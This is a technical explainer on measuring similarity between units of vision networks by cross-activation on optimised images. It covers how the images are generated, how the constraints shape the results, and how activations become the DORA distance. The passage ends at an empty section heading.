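# Measuring feature similarity in vision networks by cross-activation on optimised images

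## What is being measured: units, features and optimised images

Cross-activation on optimised images measures how similar two parts of a vision network are. A program builds an artificial image that activates one part of the network as strongly as possible, feeds that image back in, and records how strongly the other parts respond. Parts that respond to each other's images count as similar. The method needs the network but no collection of photographs, which is useful when the training images are private or too numerous to search. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, use it to sort a network's hundreds or thousands of detectors into families and to find detectors unlike the rest.

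### From pixels to units

A convolutional network turns an image into numbers through a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. The basic operation is a convolution, in which a small grid of weights, such as five by five, slides across the input. At every position, the network multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. Because the weights stay the same across the whole input, a pattern that matches them gives a high sum wherever it appears. The sums form a grid called the activation map, and a channel consists of one set of weights and its map. A layer has many channels. The last feature layer of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, has 1,280, each with a seven-by-seven map.

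Most such networks then pass each sum through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output has a minimum of zero but no maximum. A positive value usually means that some pattern is present in the image, so *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the distance measure central to this subject, characterises a unit by the images that excite it most.

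A classifier ends in a layer with one output per class, a thousand of them for the usual version of ImageNet, the standard dataset of labelled photographs. These raw outputs are called logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe a logit as the evidence for a class and the probability as the likelihood of that class given the evidence for every class. The probability of "husky" can rise simply because the evidence for other classes has fallen, so the logit is a better measure of what the husky output itself responds to.

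A "unit" can be a single neuron (one position in one channel's map), a whole channel, or a logit. Each can be treated as a function from an image to a number, the unit's activation. For a channel, the map must first be reduced to a single value, either its average or its maximum. The average favours patterns that fill the frame, while the maximum picks up one strong occurrence anywhere. Bykov and colleagues stress that the function runs from the pixels to the unit. It includes every layer in between, so one can compare two units by what they do without first knowing how either is wired.

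### Features, and why units are an imperfect handle on them

A feature is the property of an image that a unit responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. These curve detectors come in families, with one member for each orientation. As an image that excites one detector is rotated, that detector's activation gradually falls and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rises. Deeper layers have units for more complex features, such as floppy ears, wheels, and dog heads seen from any angle. Olah and colleagues think that most units, or at least most of the useful directions in a layer, have an understandable feature, but they acknowledge that other researchers doubt this.

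Even on their view, units match features only loosely. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images optimised for it contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle feature that all three share. Such a unit is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated features. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives another example from ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, in which channel 1660 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower.

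Conversely, a single feature can be spread over many units. One of the middle layers of InceptionV1 has a fairly clean car detector that combines wheels below with windows above. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several units that mostly seem to detect dogs. In such cases the natural object to study is a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero.

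Why networks develop polysemantic units is still only partly understood. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic units can arise without superposition. If two features each have their own unit and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Polysemantic units also appear in small models with spare capacity. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes in a real trained network.

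Cross-activation compares units, but people generally want to compare features. Comparing units amounts to comparing features when the units are close to pure. If a unit is mixed, there may be no correct distance between it and another unit. For example, it is hard to say how far channel 1660 should be from a unit that responds only to clocks.

### The idea of cross-activation

An optimised image is a synthetic image that a program produces by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the activation of a chosen unit. The resulting picture, which often looks strange, shows what that unit responds to most. Cross-activation is the activation of a second unit on that same image. Measuring this for every pair of units in a layer gives a table called the cross-activation matrix, with a row for each unit's optimised images and a column for each responding unit.

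Suppose a classifier has outputs for "Siberian husky", "Alaskan malamute" and "aircraft carrier". An image optimised for the husky logit should also excite the malamute logit, because the two breeds look alike, but it should barely change the aircraft carrier logit. Bykov and colleagues illustrate their measure with these classes in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using natural top images, which are the real photographs that excite a unit most. They split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 100 blocks of 500 and took the strongest image for each logit from each block. The husky and malamute logits responded to each other's photographs in nearly the same proportions, while the husky and aircraft carrier logits behaved as unrelated. For optimised images they show a different pair, husky and Samoyed, whose logits responded in about the same proportions as they did to photographs.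 The three-class example is therefore well supported for photographs, and for optimised images it is a reasonable extrapolation from a similar pair.

Real photographs can also show what a unit responds to, but the available photographs may not contain the feature. Bykov and colleagues examined a unit in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on an undisclosed set of captioned images, and found from its optimised image that it responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most are misleading. *Feature Visualization* also makes a causal argument for optimised images. Whatever appears in one is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph also contains things that merely tend to accompany the cause.

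### Three meanings of "similar"

Two features can be similar in at least three ways. The same images may excite both units, the network may compute them in the same way from earlier layers, or later layers may use them in the same way. Olah and colleagues gathered all three kinds of evidence to show that their curve detectors really detect curves. The images they optimised to excite these units contained curves. The weights from earlier units formed a recognisable procedure for detecting curves, and the later units that depend on curve detectors detected circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. All three kinds of evidence agree for curve detectors, but they may not agree for other features.

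The same activation in a channel can have largely separate causes. Hesse and colleagues calculated how much each channel in the preceding layer contributed to channel 1660 for the images of each class. The contributions for clocks and for cauliflower had a cosine similarity of only 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. The researchers then split every channel in the layer that met their criterion for being polysemantic into two copies, and removed from each copy the connections that mattered mainly for the other copy's concept. On average, the first copy kept 114% of the original activation for its own concept and gave −9% for the other. Two different units that respond to the same images may well also do so for different reasons.

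The clearest evidence that excitation and later use come apart is from language models. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that text about business and financial competition activates. When they amplified it, the model's output moved towards war. Only the two facts together suggest what the feature is for, namely phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Across several models they found that descriptions based on activating inputs usually predicted best what would activate a feature, and were generally worse than descriptions based on outputs at predicting what the feature did to the text. Nobody should carry the size of that gap over to vision networks. The logical point does carry over, and Shi and colleagues put it more strongly: a feature that one can describe well in words need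 not be one that the network uses at all. (For logits the question hardly comes up, as nothing follows them except softmax.)

Cross-activation compares what excites two units. It does not examine the weights or intervene on later layers, so two units separated by a small distance may still be built or used differently. Units that respond to the same images also do not necessarily detect the same feature. Olah and colleagues mention a detector of fur texture and a detector of whole dog bodies, which would be highly correlated over ordinary photographs despite being importantly different. Optimised images might help somewhat here. An image optimised for the dog-body unit would probably include fur and excite the fur unit too, but an image of pure fur texture might barely excite the dog-body unit, and that asymmetry would appear in the cross-activation matrix.

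### Where the method came from

The first half of the procedure dates from 2009. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted to picture what units beyond the first layer compute. First-layer weights can be displayed directly as an image, but this doesn't work for deeper layers. They proposed searching for the input that maximises a unit's activation and named the technique activation maximisation. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) credits them with introducing the problem. Erhan and colleagues used deep belief networks and stacked autoencoders, two early designs that learn without labels, trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. These networks were small by later standards and not convolutional.

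That report contains a cross-activation matrix. Erhan and colleagues fed each unit's optimised pattern to all the other units to check whether the patterns were specific. They tabulated the responses and normalised each column so that units which respond to nearly everything would not dominate. The diagonal stood out, and they concluded that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units. They would have seen a large value off the diagonal as a flaw in the visualisation. Nobody treated the off-diagonal values as the quantity to measure until thirteen years later.

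Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the approach to convolutional classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. On these larger networks, plain optimisation tends to produce high-frequency noise that excites the unit but means nothing to a human viewer, and much of the following work sought ways to suppress it. *Feature Visualization* brought these together in 2017 and gave optimised images the name many people now use for them. Bykov and colleagues generated their images with its method and turned the responses into a distance between individual units, at a time when most methods for comparing representations worked on whole layers. Their work was posted in 2022 and published in a reviewed version in 2023. They also aimed to find units that had learned something undesirable, such as the Chinese watermarks found on some ImageNet photographs.

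Neuroscientists have developed much the same procedure for living neurons. They cannot compute a neuron's gradient directly, so they record its responses to many images, train a network (a digital twin) to predict those responses, and optimise images on the twin. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019) did this for cells in the primary visual cortex, starting from white noise. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used "inception loops", which also show the synthetic images to the same neurons in the same animals. Testing the images on the real neurons matters because models trained on natural scenes often predict responses poorly for artificial stimuli such as optimised images. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) set out to reduce this weakness.

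## Making the optimised images

The procedure is the same for a classifier and for a digital twin of living neurons. A researcher chooses a target unit, freezes the network's weights and starts with an image of random noise. A program then computes how the unit's activation would change with each pixel (the gradient), changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write one step as x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x, where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. Training a network also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights rather than the images.

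After m steps the program stops and keeps the current image. This is rarely the image with the highest possible activation, because the activation has many local peaks and the climb ends near one of them, which it may not even have reached. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that results kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially.

The choice of target affects what the image looks like. A single neuron depends on only one region of the image, so the rest stays close to noise. Optimising a channel average tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses channel averages. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, have no convolutional channels, so Zhu and Cangelosi take one hidden dimension and combine its values over all patches. Researchers should record the same summary from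 the other units as the one they optimise, because otherwise the matrix mixes two different functions.

### Why the constraint decides the result

Bykov and colleagues define the optimised image for a unit f as

s* = argmax f(s), over all s in Θ,

where Θ is the set of images that the program is allowed to produce. If Θ contains every possible grid of pixels, the result is usually the meaningless high-frequency noise that troubled early work on larger networks. *Feature Visualization* traces this partly to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The noise is a perfectly good solution to the problem as stated. Researchers restrict Θ because they want to know what the unit responds to in images that resemble its normal input.

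The restriction has a large effect. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) optimised images for the logits of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The logit reached 3.22 when they applied a standard set of random distortions during optimisation and 12.4 when they did not, but the images made without distortions were further from real photographs of the class. "The image that excites this unit most" and any cross-activation computed from it therefore mean little unless the reader knows Θ.

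Many methods use a penalty instead of a strict limit and maximise f(x) − λR(x), where R is large for unrealistic images and λ sets its weight. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore serves as a rough model of what images look like. They add that in a space with one dimension per pixel, the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one.

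### The settings and what each one does

**Pixels or frequencies.** Early methods adjusted pixels directly. Most current ones describe the image as a sum of waves, adjust the coefficients of the waves, and convert the result back to pixels with an inverse Fourier transform. The program scales the coefficients so that broad patterns develop faster than fine ones. It usually also decorrelates the colour channels, because red, green and blue values are strongly correlated in photographs. This rescaling doesn't change which images are local maxima of the objective, but it changes which maximum the optimisation reaches, so two laboratories can use the same objective and get different images.

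Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, fixes the magnitude (strength) of each wave at its average over natural images and optimises only the phase (position), because people recognise objects mainly from phase. On a vision transformer, the ordinary Fourier method had put far more energy into high frequencies than photographs contain. In a study with 174 participants, MACO images helped people predict which of two partly covered photographs would excite a logit more, whereas the older Fourier images gave no significant advantage over having no images. The method is still in use, for instance in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025). It can be too strict, however. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts the optimisation from a photograph instead of noise, reports slightly noisier and lower-contrast results with MACO than with the plain Fourier method.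 Fixing the magnitudes also prevents MACO from giving a unit tuned to unusually fine texture an image with an unusual amount of it.

**Random shifts, rotations and scalings.** Before each optimisation step, the program distorts the image slightly, so a pattern survives only if it excites the unit under many small distortions. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and removes the padding. The optimisation runs for 2,560 steps. Larger distortions suppress more noise but erase real distinctions. For example, two curve detectors that differ only in orientation would probably get more similar images if the program rotated each image by up to 45 degrees instead of up to 5.

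Frequency penalties remove noise by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. They also weaken genuine edges, which puts edge and texture detectors at a disadvantage relative to units that respond to broad shapes or colours. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, chose the smallest penalty that visibly removed the noise, which seems a sensible rule. Some penalties also add content. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses one that encourages dark backgrounds. In a cross-activation matrix, a unit that responds to darkness would then seem to respond to every other unit's feature.

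A generative prior restricts the program's search to pictures that a separate image generator can produce. The results look far more realistic, but it is hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator. Bladon and Bent avoided such priors for this reason, since a face in the result might come from the generator rather than the unit. Generative priors can also distort comparisons between units. If the generator routinely adds grass to pictures of animals, grass detectors will respond to the images of every animal unit.

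Optimisation from different random starts ends at different local peaks, so researchers make n images per unit, each with m gradient steps. For their main comparisons, Bykov and colleagues used n = 3 and m = 500. They treat m as the counterpart of the number of photographs searched for each natural top image, since taking more steps, like searching more photographs, finds a stronger response. In their tests, more steps improved the resulting distance more than extra starts did. For the 1,280 channels in the last feature layer of MobileNetV2, these settings require 1.92 million gradient steps.

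One can also add a term that pushes a unit's n images apart, to reveal different things that excite it. *Feature Visualization* used this to show that a unit whose single optimised image resembled the top of a dog's head responded mostly to fur texture. But the term sometimes made unrelated objects, such as eyes, appear in the images. When computing a cross-activation matrix, one would find that those eyes excite every eye detector in the layer.

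### The same settings for every unit

Cross-activation compares units through their images, so the images should differ only because the units do. If a researcher increases the blur for one channel alone because its image looks noisy, the new image has less fine detail and the layer's texture detectors respond to it less. The channel then appears less similar to those detectors, even though the channel itself has not changed.

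Tuning each image separately is common when the aim is a clear picture. For example, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) adapts the technique to the image generator Stable Diffusion and reports the better result for each feature from runs with and without one kind of added noise. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it would make the entries of a cross-activation matrix impossible to compare fairly.

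Bladon and Bent's experiment is closer to what cross-activation needs. They used a model that predicts brain scans from video and optimised still images for seven regions of the visual cortex, with identical settings and five random starts for each. The images still differed clearly between regions, with small oriented edges for the first visual area, V1, and eyes, noses and jaws for the fusiform face area. (One of the 35 images they display is a substitute, the clearest face that their pipeline had produced.) They then tabulated the predicted responses of all seven regions to the strongest image for each. The face image pushed the predicted response of a place-selective region below zero, while neighbouring early areas responded to each other's images. The V3 image produced a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179). The V2 image also excited V1 slightly more than V2, though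 Bladon and Bent count only the V3 case as an exception.

Their objective subtracts the average predicted response of the rest of the cortex, which lowers the off-diagonal values by design. A measurement of how much two units overlap should leave that term out.

The same settings do not suit all units equally well. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits a layer's activity into many features that are meant to be purer. Mild smoothing improved the images for raw channels, but the autoencoder features were very sensitive to it. Using the same settings for both is therefore a compromise, and a matrix that mixes the two kinds of target would be hard to interpret.

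### Photographs or synthetic images?

The case for synthetic images is strongest when the available photographs lack the feature a unit detects. One example is the *Star Wars* unit in CLIP (unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of the ResNet50 version). A cross-activation matrix built from ImageNet photographs would make this unit appear similar to any others that respond to the same misleading pictures.

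Photographs also contain things that often appear alongside the feature. Of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the one that most activates ResNet18's "Siberian husky" logit belongs to the class "dogsled" and shows several dogs. The logit is also high for snowy backgrounds. Bykov and colleagues take top images from separate blocks of the dataset, so the unit is not represented by one such photograph alone.

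However, people understand photographs better than synthetic images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly excite a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. Participants were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they were also more confident and, when correct, about 3.7 seconds faster. The first experiment had only 10 participants, but a second with 23 gave the same pattern, and experts did no better than lay people.

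The test somewhat favours photographs, since the examples and the questions came from the same dataset, and it would not have caught a case like unit 744. Computing a cross-activation also doesn't require anyone to understand the image. Readability matters afterwards, when someone wants to know why two units scored as similar, and a photograph usually helps more with that. The network may also process synthetic images differently from photographs, which is a separate source of error. If a suitable dataset exists, it makes sense to compute the matrix once with photographs and once with synthetic images, and to look closely at the pairs where the results differ. Without such a dataset, synthetic images are the only option.

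### Replacing hand-made constraints with a learned image distribution

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim for the realism of photographs without being limited to a fixed collection. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising the target's activation. For a logit, the reference images are photographs of the class, and for an inner unit they are the image patches that excite it most. For inner units, the method also gives more weight to the earlier activations that contribute to the target, so that incidental background counts for less.

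ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the ordinary Fourier method. The Fourier result is worrying for cross-activation, because in nearly four in five images some other logit was higher than the one the program had been maximising. The 58 participants in a study also found VITAL's images easier to interpret. But VITAL needs reference photographs, so it loses the main advantage of synthetic images, and with ImageNet as its source it would presumably miss *Star Wars* too.

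Another approach steers a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt so that Stable Diffusion's images activate the chosen unit. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can produce only what words can describe, and many inner features have no good description.

Their own proposal starts from the distribution of natural images, p. Among all distributions whose average activation for the unit reaches a chosen level, they look for the one closest to p, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The solution is

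q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βf(x)),

which means that every natural image keeps its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the activation. At β = 0 this gives ordinary images, and a larger β favours stronger activation. A search for top photographs instead applies a sharp cut-off, and a small change in the cut-off can replace many of the examples.

EnergyDPS samples from q without using text. At each step of the diffusion process, it estimates what the finished picture will look like, feeds that estimate to the network, and adjusts the picture slightly to raise the activation. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 100 features from DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels, and tuned the competing methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models, who did not know which method had made which images, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images conveyed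 a shared concept. The average human rating was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, an earlier prompt-based method. EnergyDPS also did best on two automatic scores, but those measure image quality and are little help in judging whether an image is faithful to the feature.

In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Vis-Lens, a system that makes images without optimising each one. It learns a compressed space in which images that raise a unit's activation gather around one point and images that lower it gather around another. To make a new image, it moves an existing one towards the first point and generates the result with a diffusion model. Most of their evidence concerns brain regions, and for artificial networks they mainly show results for a few selected units. They warn that biases in the frozen generator may carry over into the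 images.

These methods produce better illustrations, but they may not produce better probes for cross-activation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation, and that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to. Realistic pictures also bring back the problem of context. If the image for a beak detector includes a branch and some sky, the sky detector will respond, and the two detectors will look more similar than they are. For a first matrix, plain Fourier optimisation with fixed settings takes less compute and is easier to reason about, provided the images pass some basic checks.

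### Checks before using an image

One check is to compare the optimised image's activation with those of the natural images that activate the unit most. If it is much lower, the optimisation has probably failed, and the unit needs more steps or, if many units have the same problem, the whole layer needs a different recipe. For logits and other units on a common scale, a second check is whether the target responds more than its neighbours, which it often did not for the Fourier images in VITAL's comparison.

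It is fairly normal for an optimised image to produce a much higher activation than natural images do. Bladon and Bent's optimised face image produced a predicted response of 0.339 in the face area, about four times the 0.080 for a portrait photograph. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found one raw channel that reached 14.3, against a usual range of 3 to 5, on an image that mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur, which they took as a sign that the optimiser had found an adversarial pattern. But one of their autoencoder features reached 10.6, against a usual maximum of 3 to 4, and its images consistently showed clean diagonal strokes that matched the dataset examples. A high ratio is a reason to look more closely at the images, but no particular value separates good images from bad ones.

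The other check is whether different random starts produce similar images. Another of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's raw channels gave butterfly shapes at one stage of the diffusion process, but at later stages it gave only noise that changed with the start. For a few units, one can compare the images by eye. For a whole layer, one can record the other units' responses to each of the n images separately and see whether the same units respond each time. Disagreement may mean that the optimisation is unreliable, or that the unit is polysemantic and each start has found a different feature. The natural images that activate the unit most can often show which. Agreement can also mislead, because an optimiser can find the same artefact every time. All five of Bladon and Bent's images for the place-preferring region showed straight parallel lines, the most consistent result of any region, but none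 was recognisable as a place.

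## Turning cross-activations into a distance

Once every unit in a layer has its n optimised images, a program passes each image through the network and records the activation of every unit in the layer. It then averages over the n images that belong to one unit. If s_i1, …, s_in are the images for unit i, and f_j is the function that unit j computes, the entry in row i and column j of the cross-activation matrix is

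A_ij = (1/n) [f_j(s_i1) + … + f_j(s_in)].

The diagonal entry A_ii is unit i's mean activation on its own images. The rest of row i contains the other units' mean activations on those images, and column j contains unit j's mean activations on every unit's images. The entries in a column share a scale because they come from one unit, but a row combines units whose scales may differ.

Averaging hides how much the responses vary between images. An entry of 6 can come from responses of 6, 6 and 6 or of 18, 0 and 0, so the separate activations are worth storing as well as the mean.

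*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports such a matrix measured in a living mouse brain, with the responses of 61 neurons to the optimised images for all 61. A second matrix averages over 20 deliberately varied images per neuron. In both, neurons responded more to their own images than to other neurons' images. Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the digital twin's predicted responses had a median correlation of about 0.75 with the measured ones. A matrix computed on a good twin should therefore be a fair guide to the real one, though individual entries may be far off.

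### Why the matrix is asymmetric

A_ij is unit j's response to unit i's images, and A_ji is unit i's response to unit j's images. The two can differ a great deal when one unit detects something general and the other something specific.

This example uses invented activations for the dog-body and fur-texture units mentioned earlier. On the dog images, the dog unit gives 10 and the fur unit gives 7. On the fur images, the fur unit gives 9 and the dog unit only 1. Dividing each response by the same unit's response to its own images makes the two directions comparable. The fur unit reaches 7/9, or 78%, of its own-image activation on the dog images, while the dog unit reaches 1/10, or 10%, on the fur images. When only one unit responds strongly to the other's images, that unit is the more general of the two, which here is the fur unit.

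A polysemantic unit can produce the same pattern. Suppose one unit responds to clocks and cauliflower, like channel 1660 in ResNet-50, and another responds only to clocks. The clock images fully excite the mixed unit, but the mixed unit's images excite the clock unit only when they show clocks. The separate activations help distinguish the two cases, because the clock unit should respond strongly to some of the mixed unit's images and hardly at all to others, whereas the dog unit should respond weakly to all the fur images.

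Asymmetry can also come from the images. For instance, if the optimiser adds grass to dog images, the grass unit would look like a general detector that covers dogs. Repeating the comparison with natural top images is only a partial check, because photographs of dogs often contain grass too.

### From two rows to an angle

Bykov and colleagues compare two units through the directions of their rows. For units i and j they take the two entries of each row that concern this pair:

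r_ij = (A_ii, A_ij) and r_ji = (A_ji, A_jj).

They call these representation activation vectors. The first coordinate is always unit i's activation and the second is always unit j's; r_ij holds the responses to unit i's images and r_ji the responses to unit j's. The pairwise Extreme-Activation distance is

d = √((1 − cos θ)/2),

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

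If the two units respond in the same proportions to both sets of images, the vectors point the same way and the distance is 0. If neither unit responds to the other's images, the vectors are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the distance is √0.5, or about 0.707. Activations taken after a ReLU are never negative, so the distance between these units cannot exceed 0.707. Logits can be negative, so their distance can go up to 1 if each unit's images make the other's activation negative.

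One advantage of using an angle instead of subtracting the rows is that the angle does not depend on a row's overall strength. If the optimiser stopped early and this halved every activation on unit i's images, r_ij would be half as long but point in the same direction. In practice, stopping early probably reduces the target unit's activation more than the other units', so using an angle removes only part of the effect.

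In an example with invented numbers, units 1 and 2 have activations of 10 and 6 on unit 1's images, and 5 and 8 on unit 2's images. The vectors are therefore (10, 6) and (5, 8).

- The dot product is 10 × 5 + 6 × 8 = 98.
- The lengths are √(100 + 36) = 11.66 and √(25 + 64) = 9.43.
- The cosine is 98 / (11.66 × 9.43) = 0.891, an angle of about 27 degrees.
- The distance is √((1 − 0.891)/2) = 0.234.

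The distance is a single number with no direction, so it doesn't show asymmetry. The dog and fur units above, with rows (10, 7) and (1, 9), have a distance of 0.41, and so does a symmetric pair with rows (10, 3.8) and (3.8, 10). Checking whether one detector is a special case of another requires the matrix.

### Scale and offset

If unit 2's output is ten times larger and nothing else changes, the rows become (10, 60) and (5, 80), and the distance drops from 0.234 to 0.051. Both vectors point almost entirely along unit 2's axis, so the angle between them is small whatever unit 1's outputs are. Adding 20 to unit 2's original output instead gives rows of (10, 26) and (5, 28) and a distance of 0.095.

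Either change can happen without affecting what the units detect. In a network with ReLUs, multiplying all the weights and the bias leading into a channel by 10 and dividing the weights leading out of it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a classifier whose logits are all 20 higher gives the same probabilities for every image. But the rows in the example would become (30, 26) and (25, 28), with a distance of 0.064.

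One of several ways to make units comparable is to divide each column by its largest entry, as the mouse study did for each neuron. A diagonal entry below 1 then shows that some other unit's images excited the unit more than its own did, which usually means that the optimisation went badly. This method needs no data and removes differences in scale, but not in offset. It also gives a channel whose highest activation is 0.01 the same weight as all the others, so channels that barely respond to anything are best left out.

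Standardising removes both problems but needs a dataset. For each unit, one computes the mean and standard deviation of its activations over a set of photographs, subtracts the mean from each entry in the unit's column, and divides by the standard deviation. If unit 1 in the example has a mean of 2 and unit 2 a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 2, the rows become (4, 1) and (1.5, 2), and the distance is 0.335. Changing unit 2's scale or offset changes its mean and standard deviation to match, so the distance stays the same.

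| Treatment of the columns | Original units | Unit 2 × 10 | Unit 2 + 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.234 | 0.051 | 0.095 |
| Divide by the unit's maximum | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.178 |
| Standardise on photographs | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

The drawback is that the distance now depends on the photographs. With a different collection, in which unit 2 averages 6 instead of 4, the same two units would be 0.290 apart. Zero also now represents the unit's average response to the collection, so below-average responses are negative. Standardised distances can therefore exceed 0.707 even for units that follow a ReLU.

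A third option is to use ranks. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* expresses each predicted response as a percentile of the same neuron's responses to 200,000 naturalistic images, masked to the neuron's receptive field and matched in contrast. Changing the scale or offset of a neuron's responses doesn't change their percentiles. In cross-activation, however, an optimised image often produces a higher response than every photograph, and all such responses get the top percentile, however much they differ. An average response also has a percentile of 50, not 0, so two unrelated units would have rows of (100, 50) and (50, 100) and a misleadingly small distance of 0.316. Subtracting 50 from every entry makes these rows perpendicular, as they should be for unrelated units.

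Bykov and colleagues standardise activations when they use photographs but leave them raw when they use optimised images, because standardising would require data again. They acknowledge that this makes the synthetic version sensitive to offsets, but report that in their experiments the angles usually matched those from photographs. They checked this on the logits of ResNet18, a fairly easy case because training a classifier pushes all its logits towards comparable ranges. Channels inside a network are under no such pressure. Even a modest set of relevant photographs is probably worth using to standardise the columns, while still taking the images from the optimiser. Without photographs, dividing by the maximum is an easy improvement on raw values for units that follow a ReLU.

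### Using the whole layer

The pairwise form uses only the two units being compared. The layer-wise form applies the same formula to complete rows of the matrix, each a vector with 512 coordinates in a layer of 512 units. Two units are then close when their images excite the same units throughout the layer, in the same proportions.

The two forms can give quite different distances. Suppose there are three units, and the first two have the rows (10, 0, 8) and (0, 10, 8). Neither responds to the other's images, so their pairwise distance is 0.707. But the third unit responds to both sets of images, which gives a dot product of 64, a cosine of 64/164 = 0.390 and a layer-wise distance of 0.552.

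Whether 0.552 is a better answer depends on the third unit. If it detects fur, and the first two detect cats and dogs, then the layer-wise form reflects a real resemblance that the pairwise form doesn't capture. This is the main argument for the layer-wise form, which usually did better in Bykov and colleagues' comparisons with human-made category distances. But if the third unit responds to almost any image, its 8s carry no information about the other two. The distance between those two shrinks further as the number of such units grows, falling to 0.260 with ten of them in the layer.

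*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* examines why 50 to 95% of the features in many sparse autoencoders never activate, especially for networks in biology and vision. It traces the problem to a few internal dimensions whose values are consistently large across inputs. In a raw cross-activation matrix, such a dimension would appear as a column of large, nearly equal numbers, which would make every pair of rows look more similar.

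Dividing by the maximum barely helps here. If the third unit's highest activation is 11, the distance in the example moves only from 0.552 to 0.572, because a column of nearly equal numbers stays nearly equal after division. The offset has to be removed, and standardising on photographs does this. The exception is a unit that hardly varies, where dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns small fluctuations into large entries.

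Without photographs, one can subtract each column's mean over all the rows of the matrix. This fails in a small layer because each unit's large response to its own images raises its column mean, which pushes its responses to all the other images below zero. For example, if the third unit's own row is (0, 0, 11), subtracting the column means from the three-row matrix gives the first two units a distance of 0.940, as if they were near opposites. The effect almost vanishes with a thousand units, so the method works in a large layer.

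The other data-free remedy is to delete the columns of units that respond to nearly everything. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) finds such units with a matrix that records only whether each neuron is active or inactive on each of about two million input samples. A neuron that is active on every sample is easy to spot, and multiplying its weights by a positive number doesn't change its entries in the matrix. The same test on optimised images would need no data. The cutoff for deleting a unit is a matter of judgement, because a fur unit that responds to a tenth of the rows is useful evidence of what those rows share.

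### When the distance behaves like a distance

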